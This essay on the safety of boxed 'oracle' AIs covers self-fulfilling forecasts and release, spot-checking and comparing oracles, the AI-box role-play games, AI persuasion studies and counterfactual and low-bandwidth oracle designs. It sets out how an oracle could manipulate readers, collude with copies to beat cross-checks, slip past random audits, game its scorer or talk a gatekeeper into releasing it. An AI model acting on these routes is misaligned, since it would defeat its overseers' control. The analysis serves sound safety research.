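The alarming forecast brings the oracle about a fifth of the penalty, because a panic is easier to predict than an ordinary month at the bank. An oracle that minimises its penalty will publish the 99% forecast and cause the run, even if it has no hostility towards the bank and no goals outside its box. A learning system might not represent the depositors at all, since it could find by trial and error that alarming forecasts score well. Its operators would see a confident prediction come true and might trust the oracle more.

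The same scoring discourages useful warnings. If a published forecast of an 80% chance of a run prompts the central bank to prevent it, the oracle gets a worse score because its warning worked.

Armstrong and O'Rourke study a milder case, in which a company's profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If the company would have made 6 and the oracle predicts 6, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. To be right, the oracle has to publish the number *x* that solves *x* = 4.2 + 0.6*x*, which is 10.5. Investors would then see a perfect forecast, but the profit would be 75% higher than it would have been without one. Armstrong and O'Rourke think the worst questions for an oracle whose answers people read are those where it can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

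A self-fulfilling forecast could also lead to an oracle's release. Suppose a laboratory asks whether its competitor will put a powerful AI on the internet this year, and the oracle answers that this is almost certain. The laboratory connects the oracle to the internet so as not to fall behind, the competitor hears of this and does the same, and the forecast comes true. An oracle scored only on accuracy could bring about its own release in this way without placing any value on being released.

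### How much safer an oracle is than an agent

*Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, covers physical security, the psychological weaknesses an oracle might exploit, and ways to measure an oracle's accuracy. It concludes that oracles are probably safer than AIs that are free to act, a conclusion LessWrong's *Oracle AI* describes as cautious.

A well-designed box rules out the many physical escape routes that a clever system with access to a factory might find, so an oracle's operators can worry mainly about what it tells them. They can also take precautions that would severely limit an agent, such as resetting the oracle after every run so that it cannot carry a plan from one conversation to the next. Restricting the oracle's information is less effective, because questions reveal a lot about the people who ask them. For example, someone who asks how to keep paying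 her mortgage on half her former salary reveals that she might accept money as a bribe.

Armstrong also estimates how much easier it is to specify confinement and accuracy than a whole system of human values. Using the length of the description as a rough measure of difficulty, he rates a safe general AI as many orders of magnitude harder to specify than a safe oracle, though he says readers need not take the comparison too literally. The bank run example suggests that the gap is smaller. The 99% forecast met both requirements, since it was accurate and came from a confined system. To forbid it, the makers would have to specify which effects of a true answer they object to, and that would require the human values Armstrong hoped to leave out.

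Bostrom compares oracles with *genies*, which carry out a command and wait for the next, and *sovereigns*, which act on their own over long periods. Operators who plan to confine a genie tightly might do better to ask it for blueprints instead of actions, which amounts to using an oracle. But according to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to his book, Bostrom thinks each type could more or less do the work of the others, so the choice among them does not limit what a system can ultimately bring about. He also doesn't think it is obvious how the three types rank in safety. An oracle that works exactly as intended will also answer questions from someone who means harm, so much depends on who controls it.

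The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will acquire resources and guard against interference. The article on AI capability control at Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, applies this argument to an oracle, a system that only answers questions. The argument implies that an oracle would have an incentive to escape its box to get more computing power and perhaps control which questions people ask.

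An oracle that earns a point for every correct answer would benefit from controlling the questions, because it would do best if people asked it only simple sums. It might manage this without leaving the box, by giving brilliant answers to easy questions and vague ones to hard questions, so that its users gradually stopped asking the hard ones. An oracle that cared only about its current answer would gain nothing from easier questions later, although a faster computer could still help it with that answer.

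### Checking answers and comparing oracles

Operators could check answers before relying on them. Armstrong suggests asking only questions that people could solve themselves given enough time, and testing a random selection of the answers. The selection has to be made after the oracle answers, so that the oracle cannot behave well only on the questions it expects people to test.

Such tests are good at finding an oracle that often misleads. If 3 answers in 1,000 are bad, a random check of 1,000 answers will miss all of them only about 5% of the time. But if the oracle manipulates in only one answer in 10,000, the same check will find nothing about 90% of the time, and one such answer may be enough for it to escape. The method also excludes the questions people most want to ask an oracle, the ones they cannot solve.

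Bostrom suggests building several slightly different oracles and releasing an answer only if they all agree on it. Armstrong explains that oracles unable to communicate with each other can lie successfully only if they all happen to tell the same lie.

Releasing an answer only when all the oracles agree works very well against independent errors. Suppose three oracles answer questions that each have ten possible answers. Each oracle is right 90% of the time, and its mistakes fall evenly on the nine wrong answers. All three give the right answer to about 73% of the questions. They all give the same wrong answer to only about one in 81,000, because 9 × (1/90)³ = 1/81,000. The oracles disagree on the remaining 27% or so, and the operators get no answer to those questions.

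Comparing the oracles' answers does not catch errors they all share. If the developers trained all three on the same flawed data, and it leads them to the same wrong answer on one question in a hundred, the operators will release a wrong answer at least that often. A fourth oracle with the same training would not lower that rate.

An oracle planning to deceive must estimate how likely the other oracles are to tell the same lie, and this probability replaces *p* in the decision rule. Oracles that have different goals and don't know each other's have little reason to expect their lies to match. Copies of one model can coordinate without secret messages, because each can work out what the others will say from what it would say itself. Running copies is also the cheapest way to get several oracles, so a company trying to save money would end up with the least protection.

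How well comparing answers works also depends on the form of the question. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any two oracles that lie about it will agree. Even with independent errors, the three oracles above would all give the same wrong answer to such a question once in 1,000 times, 81 times as often as with ten possible answers. Restricting an oracle to short answers therefore leaves it less room to persuade anyone but makes comparison a weaker check. With open-ended requests, even honest oracles will disagree. Three honest oracles that each design a chip will produce three different chips. The operators would then have to ask whether a given design is safe, which is another yes-or-no question.

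Critics argue that superintelligent systems would inevitably defeat such checks by secretly cooperating. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* calls this a familiar objection but holds that a group of systems can be trustworthy even if its members are not. That would require reliable ways to prevent collusion. Developers could vary the oracles' training data and goals, and could reward an oracle for exposing an error in another's answer, which would give each a reason not to collude. But an oracle that values release far more than any such reward would still prefer to collude if it expected the others to do so. The proposal therefore requires developers to know something about the oracles' goals, even though they want to compare answers because they are unsure of those goals.

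### Whether a pure predictor has anything to gain

These risks would matter less if an oracle could answer questions without pursuing a goal. People often suggest building a system that only predicts and so has no use for power.

In a passage from *Dreams of Friendliness* that *Superintelligence 15* quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a powerful AI needs goals even to answer questions, because it has to decide how to think. It has to choose what to learn and pick a good answer out of all possible responses. He thinks people overlook this because their own goals are so familiar. Someone who glances at her watch and replies "7:30" does not feel that she is pursuing a goal, but she wanted to answer, and earlier she wanted a watch.

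Bostrom allows that an oracle could instead be a tool that does not behave like an agent, and he counts pocket calculators as oracles that are already superhuman in a narrow field. People design calculators very purposefully, yet a calculator has no preference about the next sum. Yudkowsky's argument makes it likely that a powerful oracle must search skilfully among possible thoughts, but it does not show that the search takes into account what will happen once someone reads the answer.

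Whether training encourages a system to consider how its answers affect readers depends on how its developers score it. Language models begin by learning to predict the next word in texts that people have already written. A guess cannot change those texts, so it never scores better by influencing a reader. The bank oracle had an incentive to cause a panic only because depositors read its forecast before its developers scored it. A system trained entirely on old records of bank runs would never have scored better by causing one.

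A predictor trained on past texts could still produce a dangerous answer. Those texts include swindlers' letters, and an accurate continuation of one would be manipulative whether or not the predictor wants anything. If an operator asks it to predict what a superintelligent AI would write to its gatekeeper, a more accurate prediction would be more dangerous to read. The predictor also can't learn from old records how to choose between two forecasts that would each come true if published. Asked today how likely a bank is to fail, it might say 5% or 99%, and either could turn out to be accurate.

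A system can also come to value something other than what its training rewards, like the agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests. Training that never rewards influence does not push a predictor to seek it. This is a good reason to expect less manipulation, but the predictor could still have acquired goals of its own.

After training a language model to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on its success at tasks, both of which depend on the answers' effects outside the system. A forecaster's score also depends partly on how readers react if its developers keep updating it on predictions that the public has already read. The forecaster can then improve its score by learning to influence those readers.

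## The AI-box role-play experiments

An oracle's incentive to persuade its reader matters only if some reader would give in. Yudkowsky began testing this in 2002 with role-play games in which he played the AI and another person played the gatekeeper. He persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out in three of five games. These games and later ones by other people provide most of the direct evidence on whether anyone can talk a determined gatekeeper into opening a box. Much larger experiments have measured how well AI systems change people's opinions and raise donations, but this evidence is less direct.

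### The claim and the rules

Yudkowsky was answering people who wanted to keep an AI in sealed hardware until it had convinced them it was safe. He told them that a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than a person, would persuade them to let it out whether or not it was safe. They answered that they could always say no and could not imagine any words that would change their minds. In a July 2002 email, Yudkowsky wrote that the experiment was meant to show they were wrong.

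Yudkowsky's protocol, published after the second game, is deliberately lopsided. The players talk by text for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper does not release the AI, she wins and the AI player pays her a small sum agreed beforehand. He may lie to her, manipulate her and promise her anything within the story, but in real life he may not threaten her or offer her money or favours.

A release counts only if the gatekeeper knowingly decides to let the AI out. The gatekeeper does not lose if the person playing the AI tricks her into typing the words of release, or if she accepts a blueprint that a real AI could obviously use to escape. The game therefore tests open persuasion but not the use of designs with hidden functions, which might be an easier way for a real oracle to escape.

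The gatekeeper has to keep talking, but she does not have to be reasonable. She can ignore every argument, step out of character, or repeat her refusal. She cannot end the conversation early, consult friends, or make demands the AI player cannot act out. If she asks for a cure for cancer, he can say that he has provided one, and it counts as a working cure within the game. He also decides how the imaginary AI was built and what any test of it finds, though she can disregard this.

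The gatekeeper alone has the power and authority to release the AI. Yudkowsky noted that a real AI might instead try to persuade a night janitor with a phone. He suggested that others try versions with a committee of gatekeepers, or with a gatekeeper who can open the box but isn't authorized to. After the experiment, either player may reveal the outcome, but they may reveal what was said only if both agree.

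### Yudkowsky's five games

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean played it in July 2002 with $20 at stake. Both released the AI. *AI-Box Experiments*, the July announcement to a mailing list, linked to the messages about the Russell game, and both outcomes were known on the list within days of the second game. The protocol did not exist yet, and the players had agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum, although Yudkowsky says he followed the AI player's rules anyway.

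Yudkowsky described three more games in an essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!* People had begun offering him thousands of dollars, in one case $5,000, if he could persuade them to let the AI out. He checked that they could afford to lose the money, then won the first game and lost the next two. He stopped because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose. He never added these games to his public list, so the evidence for them is mainly his own account.

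The later games also involved a different kind of opponent. Yudkowsky's policy had been to play only against people who seriously proposed boxing as a safety strategy and said they could not imagine even a transhuman AI persuading them. Those who offered thousands of dollars did not seem to him sincerely convinced that an AI could not persuade them. They were curious, and he was tempted by the money.

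### Games by other players

The fullest record of later games comes from a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost his first game as the AI and reported it in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* recounts his next two games. He won one as the gatekeeper, by keeping a player called Fjoelsvider in the box, and the other as the AI, when a gatekeeper called SoundLogic released him. He had changed the rules so that the gatekeeper had to read and consider what the AI wrote, and could not browse the web or answer every message with one letter. A third party read the conversation and confirmed that the players had followed the rules.

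When readers asked whether the release still seemed right, SoundLogic was unsure at first, but after considerable thought no longer stood by it.

So many people then offered to play that Tuxedage accepted the two highest bids, and he lost both games. The first gatekeeper was Alexei, who had complained in public that it was not that hard to say no. The stakes were $300 for playing and $750 if Tuxedage got out. They talked for two and a half hours and wrote about 13,000 words. A rule change for this game let the gatekeeper, instead of the AI player, decide the facts of the imaginary world. Beforehand, Alexei put Tuxedage's chance of getting out at 2%, and Tuxedage put it at 90%. The second gatekeeper, who stayed anonymous, played for the same stakes over five hours and 17,000 words. He had put Tuxedage's chance below 1%, and Tuxedage had put it at 85%.

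Both men won but became less confident afterwards. Alexei thought he would have lost under the ordinary rules, and the anonymous gatekeeper thought he might well have lost if he had not read Tuxedage's earlier reports. They put Tuxedage's chance of winning against an average person at 80% and 90%. These are impressions formed just after an intense conversation that both men had paid for, and Tuxedage himself wondered whether they were rationalising the expense. Tuxedage later won again as the AI against another anonymous gatekeeper. His overall record is three wins and three losses, but one of the wins was as gatekeeper, so he won two of his five games as the AI.

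In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes a more recent game that the gatekeeper also lost. Datawitch played against a housemate called Ra and released the AI after about four hours, having been certain of winning and not prepared. No money was at stake, and the players did not announce the game publicly beforehand, though Datawitch had told a few friends and agreed to write about it afterwards.

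Other games are poorly documented. A forum discussion called *The AI Box Experiment* mentions that another player reported successes to the same mailing list in July 2002. A reader of Tuxedage's report recalled a series in which all but one gatekeeper released the AI, though the reader called this memory "extremely fallible". Others say they won easily as gatekeeper but give no details.

### What the results can establish

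One genuine release refutes the claim that nobody could be talked into releasing the AI. It also weakens the reason people gave for it, which was that they could not think of an argument that would persuade them. After winning a game, Alexei concluded that being unable to think of such an argument is a terrible way to estimate how likely one is to be persuaded.

Losses by the AI player carry less weight against Yudkowsky's position, because a more capable mind might have succeeded where he failed. But the releases do not establish his stronger claim that a transhuman AI can take over a human mind through a text terminal. They show only that particular people released the AI player on particular occasions, and at least two gatekeepers held out against Yudkowsky despite what he described as a desperate effort.

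Three releases in five games do not establish a success rate of 60%. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were 15%, three or more releases in five games would still happen about one time in forty, and if it were 95%, three or fewer would happen about as often. Tuxedage's two releases in five games give an interval from about 5% to 85%.

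The gatekeepers were volunteers from a small community that discussed AI risk constantly, and some of them paid to play. Playing more games does not reduce the error from this nonrandom sample. Selective reporting adds another bias. A reader of Datawitch's post, who had won as gatekeeper, suspected that people rarely write up a game that ended as everyone expected. If 5 of 100 games ended in a release, and players reported every release but only one in ten of the other games, the public would hear of about 15 games, a third of them releases. Even Tuxedage, who had reason to make the AI's position look strong, called a win for the AI the exception.

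But a low success rate would not reassure a laboratory much. If an AI had a 1% chance of talking its way out in any one conversation, and the conversations were independent, it would have a 63% chance of getting out at least once in 100 conversations. A boxed AI that people actually use will have far more conversations than that. If the AI can keep trying, whether any argument can succeed matters more for a real gatekeeper than the average result of a two-hour game.

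### Secrecy, stakes and make-believe

The most common objection is that nobody can check what happened. The gatekeeper might have taken a bribe or agreed to report a release so that the public would take AI risk seriously. A LessWrong post, *about the ai box experiment*, argues that the games show only that Yudkowsky can persuade someone to post a message saying they let him out. Yudkowsky denies having bribed anyone or broken the spirit of the rules, but one sceptic pointed out that he would deny it whether or not he had.

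Yudkowsky kept the transcripts secret because he thought readers would say the argument would not have convinced them. In another email, he wrote that people who do not know what happened to the gatekeeper will find it harder to reason themselves into thinking they are immune. He has a fair point, since an argument fitted to one person may not persuade another, but it is a poor reason to leave everyone unable to tell a successful argument from a side deal. Datawitch gives the better reason that both players would have talked differently if they had expected an audience.

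Outsiders can learn something from the conversation even if it stays private. One of Datawitch's readers proposed that a trusted third party read the log and answer a few set questions, such as whether the AI player offered a bribe. Outsiders had already checked at least two of Tuxedage's logs, including the one from his win against SoundLogic. That makes a crude bribe inside the chat unlikely in that game, though a private arrangement made elsewhere would not appear in the log. The programmer Hal Finney suggested that third parties question the gatekeeper in public before the game, so that everyone could see how firm the gatekeeper's resolve was.

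Yudkowsky's five games are too few to show whether gatekeepers resist better when more money is at stake. He got out in both games where the gatekeeper stood to gain $10 or $20 by refusing, and in only one of three with far more at stake. But if three of the five games were going to end in a release whatever the stakes, both low-stakes games would be among those three 30% of the time. The players in the high-stakes games also differed from Russell and McFadzean in what they believed and why they wanted to play. If higher stakes do help people resist, a gatekeeper who believed the world depended on her might be very hard to persuade.

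In the comments under Datawitch's post, one sceptic offered to play gatekeeper at ten to one, staking at least $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. Another offered similar odds. An AI player who thought he had a better than one-in-eleven chance of winning at ten to one should expect to profit on average.

The gatekeeper also knows that no AI will get loose if she agrees to release it, so she may give in out of curiosity or good sportsmanship. But everything the AI player offers her is imaginary too. A real oracle might have a treatment for the gatekeeper's sick child, while the AI player can only pretend to have one, and she can refuse it without harming anyone. Role-play therefore removes reasons for letting the AI out as well as reasons for keeping it in, and the experiments don't show which effect is larger.

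Defenders of the experiment point out that the AI player has other handicaps, since he is human, has only a few hours, and faces an opponent who knows exactly what he is going to try. A real gatekeeper might do the job every day for years. These are good reasons to think that a superhuman persuader would do better than Yudkowsky did, but it is less clear how much better, because greater intelligence does not translate directly into control. *about the ai box experiment* points out that people cannot take over the mind of a cat, and a reader of Tuxedage's report observed that a two-year-old can resist an adult through pigheadedness. Cats are a bad model for a gatekeeper because they do not follow arguments. The toddler comparison is more troubling for Yudkowsky's claim, because a gatekeeper who refuses to be moved by anything she reads may well be safe. But she would also get no use out of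 the oracle, since its operators want to learn from what it writes.

Tuxedage's gatekeepers were also the wrong people to settle the original dispute, because they doubted that Tuxedage could beat them, not that a superintelligence could. Before their games, Alexei gave a real oracle with general intelligence a 99% chance of beating him, and the anonymous gatekeeper gave it 50%. The games are therefore evidence of how persuasive one person can be, and Tuxedage himself said he was not sure what they proved.

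### How well current AI systems persuade

When Yudkowsky played Russell, a person had to take the AI's part because no AI could hold a persuasive conversation. Now AI systems can be tested directly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which prevents unwelcome results from going unreported, a problem that may distort the record of AI-box games.

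In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically of 14 minutes, with an AI or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included debaters, canvassers and random members of the public. The members of the public could earn a £10 bonus, while the others competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Because the debaters served only as persuaders, the experiments did not test whether an AI could change a champion debater's mind.

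| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching (43 returned) | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. During coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The coaching produced no statistically detectable improvement in their results. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was reliably above the AI's average.

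The AI's lead seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable factual claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of such claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

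In the last experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a British fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each participant could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

### From a survey participant to a gatekeeper

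These results greatly weaken a defence of boxing that was available in 2002, which was that Yudkowsky was unusually persuasive and no machine could match him. An AI that out-persuades world-champion debaters in text has, at least for political opinions, more of the relevant skill than almost any person playing the AI. But the results cannot be used to estimate the chance of release, because the people the AI tried to persuade were in a very different position from a gatekeeper.

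The participants had no reason to resist. They lost nothing by changing their view of a policy, and they had only just been given the £1. A gatekeeper has made up her mind in advance, knows that the AI is trying to change it, and has only one job, which is to refuse. Her decision is also yes or no, so if her willingness to open the box rises from 5 to 18 points out of 100, the box stays shut. Averages can hide complete reversals, though. Among participants who opposed a statement at the start, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the various groups of human persuaders.

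Knowing more about the issue seems to have helped people resist the AI a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew less and 5.4 among those who knew more. Knowing that the other party is an AI may not help much, since earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite found that labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Neither result comes from people who were told to expect manipulation and paid to resist it.

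The study also suggests that operators could make a boxed AI write short messages slowly, which the role-play games never tried. These limits would reduce the risk without removing it. In the study's experiments, they eliminated the AI's advantage over the best humans, but the AI still persuaded people about as well as coached debaters do, and Yudkowsky got out three times while typing at human speed.

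Another precaution is to make the gatekeeper wait. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could detect no remaining effect on giving. After thinking it over, SoundLogic also no longer agreed with the decision to release Tuxedage. That game might have ended differently if the rules had required a month away from the conversation before the box opened. A waiting period works only if the AI cannot use it to keep persuading the gatekeeper. Yudkowsky's protocol rules out this precaution, because a gatekeeper who asks for a week to think can be told that the week has passed.

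Operators could also require two people to agree before releasing the AI. As with comparing several oracles' answers, this helps much less if both make the same mistake, which is likely when two colleagues read the same arguments. Nobody seems to have reported a game with a real committee.

Repeated contact could help either the AI or its gatekeeper, because daily conversations give the AI more chances to learn what persuades her and give her more chances to catch it lying. Schoenegger and colleagues found in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) that language models were more persuasive than people who were paid to succeed, in both honest and deceptive persuasion. People complied less over repeated interactions once they had found the AI unreliable. This protects a gatekeeper who can check what the AI tells her, but it does little against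 an AI that stays accurate until the conversation in which it asks for release.

No one appears to have published a series of properly run AI-box games with a language model playing the AI. The closest study is *Among Them* (2025), which had eight language models play 640 games of social deduction, in which players try to work out who is secretly working against the group. The models used 22 of the 25 persuasion techniques that the researchers looked for, without being told to manipulate, and larger models were not necessarily better at deceiving. Because the models were talking to one another, the games don't measure how well a forewarned person would resist them.

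A proper trial would need randomly chosen gatekeepers, a real penalty for giving in, and an outsider to read the logs. It would also need many more games than anyone has played. If the true release rate were 10%, estimating it to within five percentage points would take about 140 games, roughly fourteen times as many as Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together played as the AI.

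## Two oracle designs that remove the reason to manipulate

A laboratory that cannot count on its gatekeepers to resist persuasion could try to build an oracle that gains nothing by persuading them. For example, the laboratory could switch the oracle off after it writes an answer but before anyone reads the answer. The oracle could then receive no reward for influencing the reader, but it would also receive none for being right, so it would have no incentive to answer the question.

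Armstrong and O'Rourke propose two designs that they think would be both safe and useful. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads. Their *low-bandwidth oracle* can choose only from a short list of harmless answers. Both have to work under the pessimistic assumptions of their escape model, which are that some output would release the oracle and that release brings it the highest reward.

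### The counterfactual oracle

Suppose an investment fund asks a counterfactual oracle what profit a company will make next year. The procedure has four steps:

1. The oracle writes down a number, *o*.
2. A random device decides whether to hide the number from everyone. This is an *erasure*, and it happens with a small probability, such as 1 in 100.
3. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read its answer.
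4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the year to end, looks up the profit in a source chosen beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close its number was.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, *o*).

F is the company's profit, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives the highest average score to a forecaster who reports the expected value of F. A common one is −(F − *o*)², the negative of the squared error. If the profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, a forecast of 6 misses by 2 either way and loses 4 points. A forecast of 8 loses nothing half the time and 16 points the other half, or 8 on average. The best forecast is 6, even though the profit will never be 6.

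The oracle's average reward is the probability of an erasure times its average score when one happens. The oracle cannot change that probability, so it does best by forecasting accurately for the cases that end in an erasure. Nobody reads *o* in those cases, so *o* cannot affect the profit. The best answer is E(F | E), the expected profit when nobody reads the forecast.

A message that would persuade someone to open the box now earns the oracle nothing, because a person sees it only after the oracle has received its reward of zero. After an erasure, only the scoring program receives the message, and scores it as a bad forecast. An escape attempt is therefore not worthwhile for the oracle, however likely it is to succeed.

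However, the oracle must not be able to predict or influence the random device. It earns zero whenever people read its answer, whether the answer is honest or manipulative. Its only reason to be honest is that it must write the answer before knowing whether there will be an erasure. If it could predict erasures, it could forecast carefully when only the scoring program would see the answer and write anything when people would.

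### Forecasting a world without the forecast

In the earlier example, the company would make 6 without a forecast. Publishing a forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, and only a forecast of 10.5 comes true once published. An oracle rewarded on its published forecasts should therefore predict 10.5. The counterfactual oracle predicts 6. That forecast becomes wrong as soon as the fund publishes it, but it depends on the company and not on the oracle's influence over investors. If the fund knew how investors respond to forecasts, it could work out the 7.8 itself.

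A warning is most useful when it forecasts what would happen if nobody read it. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts loses points if it warns of a bank run and the central bank then prevents it. A counterfactual oracle doesn't, because its score never depends on what happens after people read the warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about forecasts of future risks, which people hope to prove wrong by acting on them.

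Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies whose profits, without a forecast, ranged from 0 to 25. They trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profit from the company's identity. The network learned only from erasures, and its average squared error in those cases fell to zero. The error stayed above zero when the public saw the forecasts, because the forecasts themselves raised profits. If the network perfectly predicts what each company would earn without a forecast, the actual profit ends up 30% above the published forecast, which gives an average squared error of about 19 if people ask about all the companies equally often.

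The experiment confirms that the training produces the intended forecast. The network was far too simple to plan a manipulation, so the experiment doesn't test whether the design would restrain an oracle capable of manipulating people.

### Where the counterfactual oracle could fail

The argument assumes that the oracle cannot manipulate the scoring program, which is all that processes its answer after an erasure. If some answer made the program malfunction and record the highest possible score, that answer would beat any honest forecast. Accepting only a number in a fixed format would leave the oracle little room to attempt this. The developers must also avoid retraining the oracle on answers that people have read and liked. In *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, an online discussion of the design, the oracle learns only from episodes scored by an automatic system, not from those in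 which people use its answers.

Many questions cannot be scored automatically. If a hospital asks whether a treatment will work, the oracle has a reason to answer well only if someone tries the treatment after the answer is erased and the scoring program receives the result. A chip design is even harder to score, since nobody can build the chip without reading the design. The counterfactual oracle therefore suits forecasts much better than inventions. The main worry was that inventions could contain hidden functions, and the oracle avoids that danger largely because people can't use it to design them.

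Feedback is also rare. If 1% of answers are erased, the oracle would have to answer about 50,000 questions to learn from 500. More frequent erasures would speed up learning, but users would lose more answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking many questions at once and adding up the scores, so that one erasure provides feedback on all of them. This does not help with slow questions, since a ten-year forecast still takes ten years to score. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses to work out its answer. Users never lose an answer this way, but the forecasts depend on how well the system can model a situation that may never occur.

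After a real erasure, a fund that still wants its forecast will be tempted to ask another oracle, which Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against. The replacement would probably say 6, the fund would publish it, and the profit would be 7.8. If the original oracle expected the fund to do this, its best answer would be close to 7.8, and it would no longer be forecasting a world without forecasts. The method works only if the fund goes without an answer after an erasure.

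Even if the operators follow every rule, the trained system may not pursue the reward they wrote down. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design as ordinary machine learning in which developers pick training examples at random while the system is in use. Training should produce a system that minimises its error only in the current episode, on the assumption that this episode ends in an erasure. A system that also minimised its error in later episodes could have a reason to influence people now, if that made later questions easier. Dai found this problem harder than he had expected, because training has to produce "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Developers would therefore have to check what goal a system had learned.

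### The low-bandwidth oracle

The low-bandwidth oracle may still value release above everything else, and so have a motive to manipulate its operators, but they allow it only answers that they believe could not get it released. The strictest version answers a single question with "yes" or "no". To allow longer answers, the operators could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and accept only shorter ones, though nobody knows how to estimate that length with much confidence.

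People read every answer, so they can score it using their own judgement. Suppose a sponsor wants to know which of several research projects is most likely to succeed. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding the project the oracle names and another picked at random, then rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out than the random one. The sponsor does not have to define "better" in advance. It would help if the people judging the results did not know which project the oracle had picked, since they might otherwise favour it.

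The reward must be *episodic*, meaning the oracle maximizes only the reward for its next answer. An oracle that maximized its total reward over many questions could give a series of individually harmless answers that together formed a dangerous message.

A short list of possible answers does not prevent self-fulfilling ones. Suppose an oracle has to name the stock that will rise most this week. Without an announcement, stock A would rise by 8% and stock B by 5%. If the oracle's choice attracts buyers who add 2 percentage points, only A is a correct answer, because naming B would raise its gain to just 7%. But if the buyers add 4 points, naming B raises its gain to 9%, above A's 8%. Both answers are then correct, and the oracle can choose between them for any reason.

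Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*, where the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives an answer. The stock question has this property if buyers add 2 points but not if they add 4. Operators would therefore need to know roughly how strongly people will respond to tell whether the question was safe to ask.

Combining short answers can also be unsafe. Suppose the operators are confident that any 5-bit message is safe. Five bits allow only 32 different answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5, since 32 × 32 = 1,024. Checking each oracle's possible messages separately would cover 64 short messages but not the 1,024 combinations, one of which might persuade the operators to release both oracles.

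If the operators can verify the first half of the answer alone, they can reward and shut down the oracle that gave it before they run the second one. Each oracle then has a reason to get its own half right. But if the operators can score only the complete answer, each oracle may do best by supplying half of the dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore prefer questions that split into small parts that people can check one at a time. This excludes many hard questions, such as how to design something that works only as a whole.

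### When people need a forecast that allows for its own effect

A counterfactual oracle does not predict what will happen after a forecast is published, but someone who has to publish one may need to know this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies whether better scoring could make an oracle report it honestly. The paper calls a forecast a *fixed point* if it is still accurate after people have read it.

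In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the forecast affects how many readers withdraw their money. If *p* is the published probability, the true probability becomes

*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. If the penalty is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, publishing either 10% or 90% gives an average penalty of 0.09. Publishing 100% raises the true probability to 94.6% and reduces the average penalty to 0.054. An AI that minimises its penalty would therefore announce that a run is certain. The announcement would very probably cause a run, but it would still overstate the probability of one.

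Changing the scoring rule cannot reliably prevent this. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast is not a fixed point, even though a fixed point exists. For yes-or-no questions, designers who know a limit on how strongly forecasts influence events can choose a rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as they like. But these rules penalize a small error enormously more at some probabilities than at others, which would make a system hard to train. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, even with such a limit.

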